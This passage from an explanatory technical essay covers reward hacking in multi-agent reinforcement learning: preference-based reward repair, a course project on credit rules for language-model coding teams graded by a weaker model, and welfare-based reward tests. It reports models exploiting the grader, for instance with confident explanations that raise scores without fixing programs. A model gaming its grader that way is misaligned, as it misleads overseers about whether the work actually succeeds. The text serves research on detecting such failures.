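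A penalty like this could keep agent 3 away from B if agents had rarely gone there before, but it would do little if they already went there often, because the harm would then be part of the base policy.

### Repairing the reward

Instead of restricting the agent, a designer can try to correct the record. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* writes the true reward as the proxy plus a correction, which the method learns from people's preferences:

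1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show people pairs of runs, one from this policy and one from a reference policy.
3. Fit the correction to their preferences. Where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly, keep the correction small. Where it doesn't, lower the reward for the worse run rather than raising it for the better one.
4. Repeat with the corrected reward.

The ideal correction at site B is −8 per visit, but a smaller one is enough to change agent 3's choice. When the other agents are at A, any correction below −2 makes C the best option, and any below −6 also ranks B last, which is its correct position.

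In the same four tasks, the repaired rewards produced policies that outperformed the reference policy, and the method matched or beat every alternative by the end. It usually needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and it also worked with a random reference policy. Under strong assumptions, including error-free preferences, the paper proves that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy.

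The preferences came from a simulation that used the true reward, with some random noise. Real people can correct only the errors they can see, so if the people comparing the runs don't know about the harm at B, they will prefer the runs that visit it, and the correction will stay near zero. The repair may not last either. In the glucose task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

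### Changing only the credit rule

None of these methods changes how a team divides its reward. Park's 2026 Stanford course project, *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, tested whether the division matters when the recorded objective is unreliable. Park trained teams of three language models to write programs, and the only reward came from a smaller model's score of their work. Park used hidden tests to check whether the programs worked.

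Each team used one of three credit rules. Under the shared reward, every agent received the grader's score for the team. Counterfactual credit subtracted the score the team would have had with a fresh contribution from that agent. With individual grades, the grader scored each agent separately. Each rule had five runs of 240 training steps. The table shows averages on 50 new problems:

| Credit rule | Grader's score | True pass rate | Gap |
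|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Shared reward | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Individual grades | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Single agent | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |

The grader mostly erred by scoring failing programs too high. It gave a failing program at least 0.5 on about 40 percent of all problems, but gave a working program less than 0.5 on only 1.3 percent. With counterfactual credit, the gap shrank from 0.10 halfway through training to 0.03 at the end. Under the shared reward, the gap was 0.25, about 2.6 standard errors above the gap under counterfactual credit, so the differences between the rules are probably not due to chance alone.

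The theory of difference rewards does not predict this result. If an agent can add a confident explanation that raises the grader's score by 0.2 without fixing the program, its counterfactual credit rises by 0.2, just as the shared reward does. The baseline cancels only the errors that other agents cause. The two rewards have the same equilibria, and counterfactual credit should, if anything, help agents learn faster what raises the grader's score.

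One possible explanation lies in how the project used the credit. In the standard COMA update, which *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out, an agent's counterfactual credit directly determines how much more or less likely its action becomes. Park describes a different calculation, where the credit multiplies an advantage that the whole team shares. This advantage is positive if the run scored above the average for its group of four runs and negative if it scored below. The product can have the wrong sign:

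| Team's run | Agent's credit | Effect of the product | Correct direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Positive | Contribution becomes more likely | Yes |
| Above average | Negative | Contribution becomes less likely | Yes |
| Below average | Positive | Contribution becomes less likely | No |
| Below average | Negative | Contribution becomes more likely | No |

For example, suppose a run scores 0.3 in a group that averages 0.5, and replacing one agent's contribution with a fresh one would have raised the run's score to 0.6. The agent's credit is −0.3 and the team's advantage is also negative, so their product is positive and the update makes the agent's harmful contribution more likely.

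In the three-site example, when agents 1 and 2 are at A and agent 3 chooses at random, agent 3's credit is −3.33 at A, 2.67 at B and 0.67 at C. The team's advantage before rescaling has the same three values, so the product of the two is the credit squared, which is 11.1 at A, 7.1 at B and 0.4 at C. The largest push is therefore towards A, the worst of the three sites on the recorded objective, because squaring favours unusual results whether they are good or bad.

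The other two rules don't have this fault, because a score between 0 and 1 can shrink the team's advantage but can't reverse it. So if the code follows the written description, the experiment compared two rules that consistently pushed agents towards a higher grader's score with one that often pushed them the wrong way. A team that pursues the grader's score less effectively would also exploit it less, which fits that team's lower score of 0.63. This doesn't explain why the team's programs passed more tests, although their pass rate was only about 1.5 standard errors above that of the shared reward. A rerun with the standard update would show whether counterfactual credit itself made the difference.

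Çağatan and Zhao found no such benefit from finer credit. In two of their grid worlds, the models settled on the same bad strategies whether credit was given for a whole run or for each step. According to the paper, the models never tried the better strategy, so finer credit could not single it out. The comparison covered credit within one agent's run rather than between agents, so it doesn't directly contradict the course project, but it is another reason not to expect a credit rule to fix a bad objective.

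### Testing a reward against welfare

We can test for these failures by measuring a reward's degree of factoredness against W instead of Ĝ, using unilateral changes sampled from situations the trained team reaches. Assessors who don't know the agent's reward judge whether each change leaves the people affected better or worse off, and we count how often the reward moved in the same direction. The assessment can be slow and expensive because it isn't needed for training.

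With agents 1 and 2 at A, agent 3's difference reward agrees with Ĝ on all three comparisons between sites but with W on only one. Over all nine placements of the other agents, the difference reward agrees with W on 16 of 27 comparisons, although it would get a perfect score in a test against Ĝ. The local reward agrees with W on 13.

If the reward points the wrong way for 5 percent of changes, a random sample of 59 changes has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, which the assessors will catch if they make no mistakes. When effects on welfare are small and noisy, each comparison may need a large trial, as the health-advice example did.

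A random sample isn't always the best choice, because some errors matter much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues analysed a simplified policy-gradient learner with exact information about its average reward in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). They found that errors usually do little harm if the recorded reward is below the learner's starting average, since the learner moves away from such options anyway. Errors about options the learner is very unlikely to choose have little effect over a limited period of training. Underrating a mediocre option can even help, by keeping the learner from getting stuck on it.

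Shang and colleagues built accuracy measures that account for the harm from each error. These usually predicted the results of training language models better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. A designer could likewise draw extra samples from the changes that raise an agent's reward most, and from behaviour that has become more common during training. The test also needs repeating as the agents improve, because the sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found can follow a long period without visible problems.

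The operator should also record the baseline. If it falls when only agent i's behaviour changes, the agent has found a way to lower it, and the operator can use the comparison with W to see whether anyone benefited.

The assessors also need information that the record lacks. Hidden tests supplied it in the coding experiments, but for site B someone would have to ask the residents.
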